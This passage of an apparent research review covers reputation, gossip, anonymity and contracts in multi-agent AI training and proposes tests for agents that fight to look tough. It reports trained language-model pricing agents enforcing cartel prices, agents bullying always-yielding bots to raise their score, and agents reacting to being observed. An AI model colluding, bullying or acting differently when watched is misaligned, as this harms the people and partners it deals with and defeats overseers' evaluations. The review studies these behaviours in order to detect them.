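| No reputations | About 50 apples per agent, least sustainable | Most | Similar to reputations without gossip |
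| No gossip | More than 110 apples per agent, but sustainability varied widely between runs | Less | Similar to no reputations |
| Nearby agents | More sustainable and more consistent | Less | High |
| Everyone | Most apples and most sustainable | Slightly more than with local or no gossip | Lowest |

This is unusually direct evidence about reputation and fighting in trained agents, but the overall fall in fighting has a simple explanation. The reward penalised attacks on agents in good standing, so agents had a reason to attack less even if fighting never changed how others treated them.

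Comparing levels of gossip is more useful because the rule against attacks was the same throughout. When everyone shared opinions, agents aimed their beams more accurately at those with bad reputations. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then faced repeated attacks from the whole population and had little chance to recover, which would explain the lower equality. Agents can therefore also use a public record meant to support cooperation to identify whom they can safely attack.

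Local gossip kept most of the benefits without this loss of equality, so a designer may not have to choose between full publicity and full anonymity. However, Wu and Silva assume that agents report their opinions truthfully. An agent that could damage a rival's reputation by lying might get others to fight that rival on its behalf.

### Language models that cannot identify each other

The evidence for language models is weaker. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) set up a fully anonymous society of five agents running on the same model. In each episode, every pair plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents see what has happened in the current match and how often agents cooperated or defected in earlier episodes, but they never learn who did what. The prompts tell none, 40% or all of the agents to keep cooperating even after a partner defects.

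The researchers record when each agent first defects in a match and whether this happens earlier in successive episodes. Their design can test whether a few committed cooperators keep an anonymous group cooperating, but it can't measure how much cooperation anonymity removes, because it has no matching society with visible names. Agents can also still retaliate within a ten-round match. A designer could add a second society that differs only in giving each agent a stable name.

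Another of their tests comes closer to measuring the effect of being recognised. A model plays a single round after being told either that future opponents will see its choice or that the choice is anonymous and will not be recorded. The difference in cooperation measures how much the model responds to expecting to be seen. Since the episode ends after that round, a model that cooperates more in public may be following a habit from its training text. The test is still useful before multi-agent training because it takes little compute and shows whether the model will start that training with a tendency to respond to an audience.

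The team tested small open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to current frontier models. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. Models trained to reason at length tended to pursue immediate payoffs, but several returned cooperation more often after a short reminder to maximise their total payoff over all rounds. If a reasoning model defects among anonymous partners, a designer should try such a reminder before concluding that anonymity is the cause.

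Anonymity can also help language models work together. It did in the experiments by Del Giudice and colleagues, where agents shared a goal and did not need to track who had contributed.

### Measured changes in cooperation and fighting

The table compares what each study found when it removed or limited information. Only Wu and Silva's Harvest experiment measured both cooperation and fighting.

| Game and study | What was hidden or removed | Change in cooperation | Change in fighting or punishment |
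|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, people (McKee and colleagues; Hughes and colleagues) | Individual colours and others' cleaning records | Cleaning down 15%, returns down 20% | Not reported |
| Clean Up, agents (same studies) | Accurate information about others' cleaning, which also affected the reward | Cleaning down 29%, returns down 44% | Not reported |
| Donation game (Song and colleagues) | Gossip | Noticeable fall | Not measured |
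| Donation game (Song and colleagues) | Learning from direct encounters | Cooperation never emerged | Not measured |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (Wu and Silva) | Reputations and the reward for them | From about 95% to consistent defection | Not measured |
| Harvest (Wu and Silva) | Reputations and the reward for them | Apples per agent down by more than half, less sustainable harvesting | More fighting |
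| Harvest (Wu and Silva) | Gossip, compared with opinions that reach everyone | Fewer apples, less sustainable harvesting | Slightly less fighting |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, language models (Jung and colleagues) | Partners' identities across episodes | No identifiable society for comparison | Not measured |
| Chicken (Rachum and colleagues) | Opponents' numbers | Not measured | Weaker pecking orders; number of fights not reported |

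## Keeping cooperation while removing the reward for toughness

Anonymity hides both favours and fights. More selective designs are meant to remove the reward for fighting but keep the reward for helping. A designer can keep fights out of the record, publish independent evidence of how agents behave in disputes, charge agents for new names, or replace reputation with contracts and mediators. Researchers have tested most of these designs for their effect on cooperation but very few for their effect on fighting, so claims about how they affect toughness are mostly inferences.

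### Recording help but not fights

The most direct approach is a public record that lists kept and broken agreements but leaves out fights. Suppose six agents with this record meet at random, with the payoffs of the earlier food example. Every later partner knows whether an agent helped, so an agent that helps loses 1 now and gains 5.86 later. A later opponent knows about a fight only if it was the other fighter, which has a probability of 1/5, so an agent that fights loses 3 now and gains only 1.17 later. The agents therefore have no reason to fight just to look tough, even though they keep their names.

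Agents can cooperate with a very short record of each other's behavior. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues trained 30 agents to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with partners they chose. Each agent remembered only the last action it knew each other agent had taken. When agents knew only what others had done to them, both sides cooperated in fewer than 20% of games. This rose to just over 40% when the chosen partner, as well as the agent that chose it, learned from how the pairing turned out. Adding one randomly chosen witness to each game raised mutual cooperation above 90%. A designer might therefore sustain cooperation by letting a few agents see acts of help, and remove the reward for toughness by letting none see fights.

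These agents could punish a defector by choosing another partner. That wouldn't work in every dispute, because an agent fighting over territory may want others to stay away.

A record of agreements can also fail because a threat can be phrased as an agreement. An agent might promise not to attack a rival if the rival leaves it the best patch, and then keep its word. The record would list a kept agreement, and the agent would have been rewarded for toughness. To prevent this, the environment could record only agreements that leave both sides better off than if they had never met.

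### Judging a refusal by who was refused

If a record lists only actions, an agent that refuses to help a cheat looks like a cheat itself. A social norm solves this with a rule that turns each action into a good or bad label. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four such norms:

| What the agent did | Scoring | Stern judging | Simple standing | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
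| Helped a good partner | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad partner | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Stern judging separates justified punishment from plain defection. The central observer in the experiments of Anastassacos and colleagues used this norm, but the agents mostly defected anyway. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) got better results with 500 Q-learning agents, which learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing but ended up defecting under scoring and shunning. Once enough agents acted on the reputation labels, the rest quickly followed, and this took fewer agents under stern judging. Details of the learning algorithm also made a large difference, which may help explain the earlier failure.

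Defecting only meant withholding help in these experiments, but in Chicken it means standing firm. Under stern judging, an agent that meets a bad opponent would therefore have to fight to get a good label, because giving way would earn it a bad one. This doesn't reward toughness in general, because an agent that also fights good opponents loses its good label.

*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) examines whether such norms work in Chicken. It evaluates all 1,048,576 combinations of a simple strategy and a norm across the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. In all the combinations that were both highly cooperative and highly stable, agents in good standing cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones, and the norm labelled agents good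 exactly when they acted as the strategy required.

Stern judging passes this test but is unstable in some Chicken games. When two agents with bad labels meet, it requires them to fight, and both regain their good labels by doing so. If fights are damaging enough, an agent that yields instead does better, even though it takes longer to recover its label. Peña and colleagues found that a "contrite" strategy avoids this problem. It differs only in that an agent with a bad label always cooperates, and the matching norm restores its good label for doing so. When labelling errors are very rare, this is the only kind of highly cooperative system that stays stable in every game they considered. It also suits a designer who wants fewer fights, because agents can recover from a bad label peacefully.

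The guarantee holds only if the players' combined payoff is highest when both cooperate. In the Chicken payoffs of Agapiou and colleagues, two agents get a total of 6 if both yield, but 7 if one stands firm and the other yields. A designer could make the theorem apply to that game by cutting the reward for standing firm against a yielder from 5 to below 4.

Peña and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the same labels. If agents keep their own opinions and sometimes make mistakes, stern judging can stop working altogether. When A refuses to help C, observers that think C is bad will approve of A and those that think C is good will disapprove, so a disagreement about C becomes a disagreement about A. *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) shows that each agent then ends up with a good label half the time, however it behaves. A designer who uses stern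 judging should therefore store one shared label for each agent.

### When agents pass off aggression as punishment

Punishment can keep cooperation stable when the benefits of helping would otherwise be too small. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) finds this for norms under which an agent can give up some of its own payoff to harm a bad partner and still keep its good label, as long as it doesn't give up too much.

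But if agents can fight bad opponents without penalty, they have a reason to make their fights look justified. An agent might provoke a rival into striking first, or look for opponents whose bad labels come from minor offences. Agents in Wu and Silva's Harvest game already used widely shared opinions to pick targets with bad reputations.

The danger is greatest when the record can't show who started a fight. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, identify which records can support cooperation in a large population where a few agents follow fixed habits. Agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with strangers after seeing a small sample of each partner's past encounters.

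| What the record shows about an encounter | When cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| The partner's action | If defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator |
| That someone defected, but not who | If defecting on a cooperator gains less than half of what the cooperator loses |
| Both sides' actions | Same condition |
| The partner's action, but only if the other side cooperated | In every Prisoner's Dilemma |

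With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of Agapiou and colleagues, a player earns 2 more by defecting than by cooperating if its partner cooperates, and 1 more if its partner defects. A cooperator loses 3 when its partner defects instead of cooperating.

A record that shows conflicts but not who started them fails in such a game because it harms victims as much as attackers. To deter defection, later partners would have to defect more than half the time when they see a conflict on someone's record. But each defection puts a conflict on both the attacker's and the victim's records, so it leads to more than one further defection on average, and defection spreads.

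The last kind of record works because it omits how an agent treated a defector, so agents can defend themselves without looking like cheats. A record for disputes could likewise omit what an agent did to an opponent that attacked first. Fighting back would then neither damage the agent's good name nor make it look fearsome. The environment logs every move, which usually shows who attacked first, though a provocation such as blocking a rival's path may go unnoticed. Extending the approach to disputes is an inference, because Heller and Mohlin didn't study games like Chicken.

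### Who writes the record

Leaving some actions out of agents' records preserves cooperation only if the agents don't choose what to leave out. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models players who meet random strangers and can erase the newest entry in their own records. Partners see the remaining entries, but not when each was made or how many games the player has played. If players live long enough and one action is best in a single game whatever the partner does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they almost never cooperate, however patient they are.

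A player can always erase its latest act and keep the record it had, so its record never gets worse and can't deter defection. The record can still reward cooperation, but only until the player has the best one available. A long-lived player therefore either rarely cooperates or soon reaches the best record and defects for the rest of its life.

Pei finds an exception when lifespans are moderate and a player gives up less by cooperating against a defector than against a cooperator, as in the payoffs above. In that case, "juniors", who have never cooperated, cooperate with "seniors", who have cooperated at least once and now defect against everyone. With long lifespans, there would be too many seniors for the status to be worth earning. A designer probably would not want this kind of cooperation, because agents cooperate in order to exploit newcomers later.

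The theorem makes no such prediction for Chicken, where neither action is always best. But an agent that could edit its record would presumably keep the fights it won and erase the times it backed down, so voluntary disclosure might favour toughness over cooperation. The environment should therefore write every entry itself. If agents must have some control, the environment could show the total number of encounters beside each record, so that partners can tell when entries are missing. Pei's proof relies on records that don't reveal this.

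### Publishing other evidence of toughness

Fighting to build a reputation works only while opponents are unsure how tough an agent is. In the chain-store game, a normal store loses by fighting and a tough store always fights. Dilmé and Kolb add a noisy public signal of the store's type after each round. A normal store's reputation for toughness then tends to decline as the signals accumulate, so a fight restores it only temporarily.

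In a long game, the store can still keep out all the early rivals if a fight costs no more than a certain threshold. Without signals, this threshold is the ceiling given earlier, V × γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as the store becomes more patient. With signals, the threshold stays finite, and for a very patient store it equals the value of keeping out the rivals that one fight deters before the signals wear the reputation down again.

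Even fairly weak evidence can lower the threshold substantially. In their numerical example, a single signal would identify the store's type correctly about 63% of the time, and a rival gains as much by entering unopposed as it loses in a fight. Their formulas then give a threshold below 5V however patient the store is, compared with 19V at γ = 0.95 and 99V at γ = 0.99 without signals.

Deterrence persists if the signals are too weak relative to the losses from fighting. It can also persist with strong signals if the game has no fixed end, or if both sides choose at the same time, as in Chicken. The result therefore applies best to episodes of known length in which one agent challenges and the other responds.

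Publishing evidence may also increase the number of fights, because moderately informative signals encourage rivals to enter, and a normal store sometimes fights them. If the signals are nearly perfect, rivals enter and a normal store shares the market instead of fighting. A rise in fights could therefore mean that deterrence has weakened.

In training, the designer could get the evidence by running each agent in private games, whose outcomes later partners never learn, and publishing how often it fought. Dilmé and Kolb assume that the store can't influence the signals. But an agent whose later rewards depend on its published score would have a reason to fight in the private games too, so the designer would have to keep those games out of training or make them hard to recognise.

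Even accurate evidence removes only the reward for bluffing. Opponents would still give way to an agent that really fights every time, and that agent would no longer have to prove that it will. Under evolutionary population training, this could favour agents that fight out of habit.

### What a new name should cost

An agent that can change its name freely can escape a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that newcomers are worse off as a result. In its model, players are paired at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

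Players who can't change their names can all cooperate and punish anyone who defects. But when names can be changed, a player does better to defect, take a new name and return as a trusted newcomer. Players can prevent this by imposing "dues" on newcomers, who must accept poor treatment from established players before anyone trusts them. Suppose each newcomer cooperates in its first round while established players defect against it. A player that defects and takes a new name gains 1 immediately but usually loses 2 in the next round, when it gets −1 as a newcomer instead of 1. If 5% of players are new each round, these dues lower the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95.

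Players could avoid this loss by distrusting newcomers only after an established player has misbehaved. But a single mistake or malicious player would trigger that distrust. In a pool of 100 agents that each make a mistake in 1% of rounds, at least one makes a mistake in 63% of rounds. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no equilibrium does much better than distrusting all newcomers.

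"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" considers two remedies. An entry fee makes it expensive to start again under a new name, so players can trust newcomers, but it also keeps out players who would gain little from taking part. The other remedy gives each participant one permanent pseudonym per community, with no link to its real identity. This is easy in training because the designer assigns the names. An agent could keep one name throughout an environment and have an unrelated name in each other environment, so that a reputation for toughness wouldn't carry over.

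Charging people a small fee to hide their identity can sustain cooperation. In *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, Kamei had 236 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners in groups of four. In some sessions, players could choose each round whether to show their identity. When hiding was free, some people hid and cooperation broke down. When hiding cost two points, which was 40% of the immediate gain from defecting on a cooperator, almost everyone showed their identity and cooperation was about as high as when nobody could hide.

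Letting agents change names easily probably doesn't remove the reward for toughness. An agent that has backed down can change its name, while one that others fear will keep it. Any newcomer might then be an agent that backed down under an old name. Opponents would therefore have more reason to challenge newcomers, who would in turn have more reason to fight early. No experiment covered here tests this reasoning, but it suggests that a designer worried about toughness should make names hard to replace.

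### Why trained agents mistreat newcomers

Without records, an agent that is free to leave can cheat one partner after another. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study agents that can leave at any time and start again with a stranger. Partners can deter this cheating by starting every relationship with a period of low cooperation and low payoffs, which they call hazing.

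In one of their examples, full cooperation earns each player 8 a round, partial cooperation 2 and mutual defection 1. A defector gets 17 from a full cooperator and 11 from a partial one. If new partners cooperated fully at once, a player could defect for 17 against each of them in turn. If everyone instead defects in the first round, cooperates partially in the second and cooperates fully from then on, a player who cheats in the second round and leaves averages (1 + 11)/2 = 6 a round. One who waits until the third round to cheat and leave averages (1 + 2 + 17)/3 = 6.7. Both averages are below the 8 a round from full cooperation, so a patient player does better by staying.

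In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), 20 Q-learning agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used by Agapiou and colleagues. After each round, either partner could leave and get a random new partner it knew nothing about. Most agents learned to defect in the first round, stay, and then cooperate. Both sides eventually cooperated in about 75% of games. When the environment redrew partners every round, the agents quickly learned to defect.

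Fleischmann and colleagues' reasoning implies that one round of hazing shouldn't quite be enough here, because a serial cheat would average (1 + 5)/2 = 3 a round, the same as a cooperator. Russell and colleagues argue that leaving is worse for an agent in a population because it doesn't simply restart the same relationship. Cooperators tend to be in stable pairs, so an agent that leaves mostly meets other defectors.

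When the team let agents use a separate policy for the second round as well, most defected in both of the first two rounds, and cooperation fell to about 60%. Learning was also slow. Agents mostly defected early in training, and cooperation after the first round became common only after 100,000 episodes and stabilised after about a million.

Hostility towards newcomers can therefore help sustain cooperation, and it need not be an attempt to look tough. Penalising first-round defection might let agents gain by exploiting one partner after another. It would be safer to penalise leaving a partner first, and then check whether the hostility fades.

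### Contracts, mediators and repeated partners

A designer can also try to support cooperation without reputations. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to do this with six language models from 2024 and 2025. The models played four games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

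- With repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round.
- With reputation, players get new partners every round and see what those partners did in their last three rounds. A fuller version also shows how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them. For example, it might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect if anyone doesn't.
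- With contracts, players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
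|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, short record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, every mechanism can support full cooperation. Reputation seems to have done worst because the models didn't reward good records. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history yet, and defected 80% to 100% of the time against those that had defected. In the reasoning they wrote before acting, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players far more often than under the other mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that reputation requires all the other players to judge a dispute between two players correctly.

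The models saw raw histories of past actions, without labels from a norm such as stern judging, and the researchers didn't train them together. The result is a reason to be cautious about giving language models such histories, but it doesn't show that reputation can't work. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing records with explicit norms.

Scores under contracts also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. One version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. A designer should check who pays whom as well as the total.

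None of the four games was a dispute like Chicken, but the payoffs suggest how contracts and mediators might work there. Using the Chicken payoffs of Agapiou and colleagues, suppose a contract makes an agent that stands firm pay 2.5 to one that yields. Standing firm against a yielder then earns 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from mutual yielding, so a reputation for toughness becomes worthless. A mediator could instead toss a coin to decide who yields whenever both agents delegate, giving each an average of 3.5. If only one delegates, the mediator would stand firm for it, so the other could get at most 2.

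An agent could still benefit from a reputation for toughness by refusing to take part in mediation or contracts. Suppose agent A knows that B never delegates and always stands firm. A gets 0 if it delegates and 2 if it yields on its own, so it yields and B gets 5. An agent could also become known for rejecting every contract that doesn't favour it. Models couldn't build such reputations in the CoopEval games because they played each mediation or contract game only once. A designer can prevent this problem by building the payment into the environment's payoffs, where no agent can refuse it, but this works only while the designer controls those payoffs.

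## Testing whether the trained agent still seeks a reputation

A training run can end with high rewards and few fights for three reasons. The agents may give way out of habit, whatever their partners do. They may hold back because they expect retaliation. Or each may be ready to fight back, so nobody attacks. As in the chain-store game, agents that rarely fight can still have a strong reputation for toughness.

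Why an agent is peaceful matters once it meets new partners. An agent that is peaceful out of habit is easy to exploit. One that is peaceful only to avoid retaliation may attack a partner that can't retaliate, and one that is ready to retaliate may turn an accident into a long fight. To tell these agents apart, a designer has to stage events that are rare in ordinary play, such as an unprovoked attack, and see how the agents respond.

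### Forcing one agent to cheat

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) presents a test of this kind for AI agents that set prices. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and in each round they choose their prices at the same time. If each firm maximises only its current profit, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about 1.93, the monopoly price. When both charge a high price, each forgoes the immediate gain it could make by undercutting the other.

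The test has four steps:

1. Save a running market and copy it, including each agent's history and the random numbers that will determine its later choices.
2. In one copy, make one firm cut its price by 10% for a single round. Leave the other copy alone.
3. Let both copies continue, and compare the rival's prices in the two.
4. Compare what the firm that cut its price earns over the next few rounds with what it earns in the undisturbed copy.

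Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the test makes one of them charge 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in that copy and still charges 1.81 in the other, it has matched the full cut, which counts as a response of 1. A response above zero isn't enough to show punishment, because a firm that cares only about its current profit also lowers its price when undercut, by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore say that a trained pair enforces high prices only if the rival responds by more than such a firm would and the cut leaves the cheating firm worse off.

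To check the test itself, they also copied a market without changing anything. The models they ran on their own servers gave identical answers in both copies in 94–98% of calls. OpenAI's models, which don't reliably repeat the same random choices, did so in only 23–45% of calls. This adds noise but doesn't favour either result. A language model told to punish price cuts responded by 1.72, so the test can detect punishment.

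### Equal profits, different responses

In the main experiments, Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in 16-round games. They varied the rival it trained against, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the results of one training run per rival. The last column is the cheating firm's gain over nine rounds, as a multiple of one round's competitive profit.

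| Training rival | Usual price | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the agent learned to add a fixed 0.50 to its cost and ignore its rival. When the team multiplied all costs and prices by ten, the agent still added about 0.50, although the competitive markup had risen to 4.73. A price cut against this agent loses money even though the agent doesn't respond, because prices are already close to the competitive level. So a loss after a price cut is not, by itself, evidence of punishment.

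Against tit-for-tat, the agent learned that undercutting brings a matching cut in the next round, so it kept its price high. But it never learned to punish price cuts, because tit-for-tat never cuts first. When the agent was paired with a copy of itself, either could have profited by cutting its price, yet neither did. An agent trained with partners that retaliate can therefore keep its price high out of habit, even with partners that would not retaliate. All three runs with this model gave the same result, but a larger model and one from another family lowered their prices when paired with their own copies.

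The cheater normally charges the monopoly price but undercuts it by 10–25% in about half of all rounds. Against this rival, the agent learned to copy its rival's last price, which amounts to tit-for-tat. It did so only because matching a cut was immediately profitable. Even so, two such agents deter each other from large cuts.

The last two rows of the table can't be told apart by prices and profits. In both, the agents charge 2.00 in nearly every round, so prices vary too little to estimate how one firm responds to the other. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, both again charged 2.00. The forced cut showed that the cheater-trained agent was the one enforcing the price, because cutting against it lost 0.49, while cutting against the other agent gained 0.40.

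Enforcement was also unreliable. Only four of the nine runs against the cheater produced pairs that enforced high prices, two of them narrowly. In three others, the rival matched the price cut, but the copies then took turns being the cheaper firm, which made cheating profitable. In the remaining two, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below. One of those two policies had priced, responded and earned like the others during training, so the difference would not have been visible even in a full training log. Small cuts also escaped punishment. In the run in the table, cuts of up to 5% were profitable, but cuts of 20% were not.

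With only nine runs, the 95% interval for the share with enforcement is wide, from 14% to 79%. The experiment also has only two firms and no onlookers, so it measures retaliation within one relationship rather than reputation.

### The costly fight that agents rarely tried

One part of the experiment comes close to testing toughness, because the agent had a reason to accept lower profit now to face fewer challenges later. It could stop the cheater for ten rounds by starting a price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 less than both the competitive price and the cheater's price. This reduced the agent's profit in the current round by 27% of a round's competitive profit. Over a 16-round game, answering every cheat with a price war would have earned the agent 5% more than the best alternatives.

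None of the nine runs learned to answer cheating with a price war. Each tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. A price war early in a game would have been well rewarded, but training can't reinforce an action that the agent hardly ever takes. Q-learning agents, which try every price at random, learned to wage price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but they had thirty times as much experience. With about as much experience as the nine runs had, they learned to do so in only 1 of 50 runs.

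The team then replaced one in ten of the agent's responses to cheating with a price war and trained on the result. All four runs learned the behaviour, and by the end 30–58% of the agents' own responses were price wars. But in three of the four, the agents mostly started price wars only in circumstances like those in training. In one run, their response depended on the round number, which the prompt displayed. A 20% price cut in round 3 set off a war that cost the cheating firm 3.83, while the same cut in round 51 cost it only 0.39, because its rival lowered its own price in step without starting a war.

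So if an agent doesn't fight for a reputation, the reason may simply be that it has never tried to. Longer training, more random exploration or a few demonstrations of aggressive play could change that, even if the rewards stay the same. A test in one kind of situation can also miss behaviour that appears in another.

### Adapting the test to reputation

The following test is a proposal that applies the same method to reputation. None of the studies covered here has run it.

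1. Run the trained agent in its usual environment and make a partner challenge it over something both want. The challenge has to be forced, because others may rarely challenge an agent they fear.
2. Save the state just before the agent decides whether to fight, and copy it.
3. Change one thing between the copies, keep the random numbers the same, and record whether the agent fights.
4. In a separate pair of copies, force the agent to fight in one and yield in the other. Let the game continue, and record how often onlookers challenge the agent later.

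Step 3 measures whether the agent behaves differently when a fight could affect its reputation. Step 4 measures whether fighting would work, which gives an estimate of D in the earlier inequality.

Three changes are worth testing in step 3. The first is to add or remove an observer that will meet the agent later. The second is to let the partner keep a name the agent knows or give it a new one, without changing its policy. The third is to have the dispute happen early, with perhaps ten meetings left, or late, with two left. In the earlier food example, a fight was worthwhile only if at least four meetings followed, so an agent that fights for its reputation should fight less when the dispute happens late.

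| What the agent does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fights more in front of an observer it will meet again, especially early on | It seeks a reputation for toughness |
| Fights more against a known partner, with or without an observer | It retaliates, or tries to deter that partner |
| Fights more in front of any observer, even one it will never meet again | Being watched triggers a habit |
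| Fights equally often in every copy | It has a fixed habit |

The late copy is the least reliable of the three. Tran and Yu's agents trained on 16-round games and could see the round number, yet every pair that held a high price kept it until round 100. None had learned that retaliation loses its value near the end. Fighting less when few meetings remain supports a reputational explanation, but that explanation may still be right if the agent doesn't fight less.

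The agent must also be able to perceive what the test changes. If it never observed onlookers in training, it may respond arbitrarily to one in the test. A designer could avoid this by training the agent with onlookers that never act on what they see.

Several of Tran and Yu's controls also apply here. One is to test an agent that should fail, such as one trained among scripted onlookers that yield to known fighters. If the test doesn't flag that agent, a pass by another agent is weak evidence that it doesn't seek a reputation. Another control is to test the opposite deviation. Tran and Yu's Q-learning agents cut prices after a rival cut its price, but also after a rival raised it, so they were punishing any departure from routine. The equivalent in a dispute is to make a partner yield unexpectedly and check whether the agent attacks anyway.

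A designer testing a language model can also change its stated goal. GPT-5.2, which Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, matched a 10% price cut in full. In one market with unusually high prices, they kept the history and the model's written plan but told it that only the current round counted. Its response fell to 0.40 of the cut, about what a firm with no interest in the future would do. If an agent fights in front of observers but stops when told that only the present counts, it was probably fighting for the sake of later meetings. This check covered only one market and four price cuts, so a designer would need more repetitions.

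### A worked example with a pass mark

Suppose a designer wants to know whether an observer makes an agent more likely to fight. Before testing, the designer decides that an increase of up to 5 percentage points is acceptable. The agent passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below 5 points.

The designer trains ten agents from different random starting points and forces 1,000 disputes on each, only one per episode because disputes in the same episode influence each other. For one agent the results are:

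| | Fights without observer | Yields without observer |
|---|---|---|
| Fights with observer | 160 | 60 |
| Yields with observer | 40 | 740 |

The agent fights in 22% of disputes with an observer and 20% without, an increase of 2 points. The standard error depends only on the 100 disputes in which the two copies differ, and is about 1 point. The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 4 points, and this agent passes. If the two copies used unrelated random numbers, the designer would need about 3,300 disputes in each condition for the same precision.

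That result covers one agent. To judge the training method, the designer has to treat each training run as a single observation. If the average increase over the ten agents is 2 points and the standard deviation between them is 3, the interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points and the method passes. With the same figures but only five agents, the upper limit would be 5.7 points, and the designer couldn't tell whether the method passes.

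An average can also look safe when one agent in ten is dangerous. If one training run in ten produces an agent that fights to build a reputation, ten runs have only a 65% chance of including at least one such agent, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%. Since Tran and Yu's identical training runs gave such different results, the designer should test the particular agent that will be deployed, even if the method did well on average.

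The same replays can measure cooperation if the designer replaces the dispute with an opportunity to help. The agent should then pass or fail based on how much it helps, not on how much an observer changes its behavior. An agent that helps 90% of the time whether or not anyone is watching shows no sign of seeking a cooperative reputation, but the designer has no reason to reject it.

### Partners the agent has never met

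The replay test covers partners from the agent's own training. Agapiou and colleagues designed Melting Pot to test agents with partners they have never met. Researchers can train their agents in an environment for as long as they like, then test them without further training alongside bots that were not part of the training. In the repeated Chicken game, two players usually interact more than 50 times per episode. The team trained five of its own baseline agents together and drew two for each game.

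In the game, players walk around a map collecting "hawk" and "dove" items, then fire a beam to start an interaction. The mix of items they hold determines how they play. Each player begins with one of each, so a player that collects three more hawk items plays hawk with a weight of 80%. It can't see what its partner has collected. If both hold that mix, each gets 1.24 under the Chicken payoffs given earlier, compared with 3 if both yield completely. Escalation is a matter of degree, so a designer should log the mix of items at each interaction instead of counting fights.

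Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the agents under test, so an agent can score well by behaving in ways the designer wants to avoid. Against a bot that always yields, for example, an agent scores highest by always standing firm. Agapiou and colleagues explain that in a territory game where eight bots do nothing, an agent can do very well by knocking out all its potential competitors at the start and claiming the whole map.

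They suggest recording the bots' average reward as a secondary measure. It is essential here because a high score for the agent combined with a low score for the bots indicates bullying.

The designer can then use the bots described earlier to help explain an agent's behaviour. The designer can pair the agent with the bot that always yields and the one that yields until attacked, and record how soon it attacks a partner that has done nothing to it and whether it stops if the partner fights back. The bot that opens by playing hawk tests whether the agent can defend itself. An agent that never attacks but also never resists this bot may be peaceful only out of habit.

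A two-player game has no audience, so these scenarios test exploitation and retaliation but not reputation. Melting Pot also has a version of Chicken for larger groups, in which players choose whom to interact with. A designer could add bots that yield to agents they have seen fight, and compare the trained agent's behaviour with and without such bots nearby. Players see only part of the map, so the designer has to log which bots could have seen each fight.

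Episodes last at least 1,000 steps and then have a 10% chance of ending after each additional 100 steps, so an agent can't know which interaction will be the last. This suits a test of ordinary play, but the designer would have to add a visible countdown to compare early and late disputes.

### Giving back names and memory

An agent may pass every test while anonymous and then be deployed in a system that shows names and keeps notes, like the one in which Avalon players cited one another's past games. A further proposal is therefore that designers who used masking or resets in training should retest the agent without them.

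| | Memory cleared between episodes | Memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| Names hidden | The conditions of training | Does the agent hold grudges against partners it recognises by other clues? |
| Names visible | Does a name alone change how it plays? | Does it fight or help more now that others can remember? |

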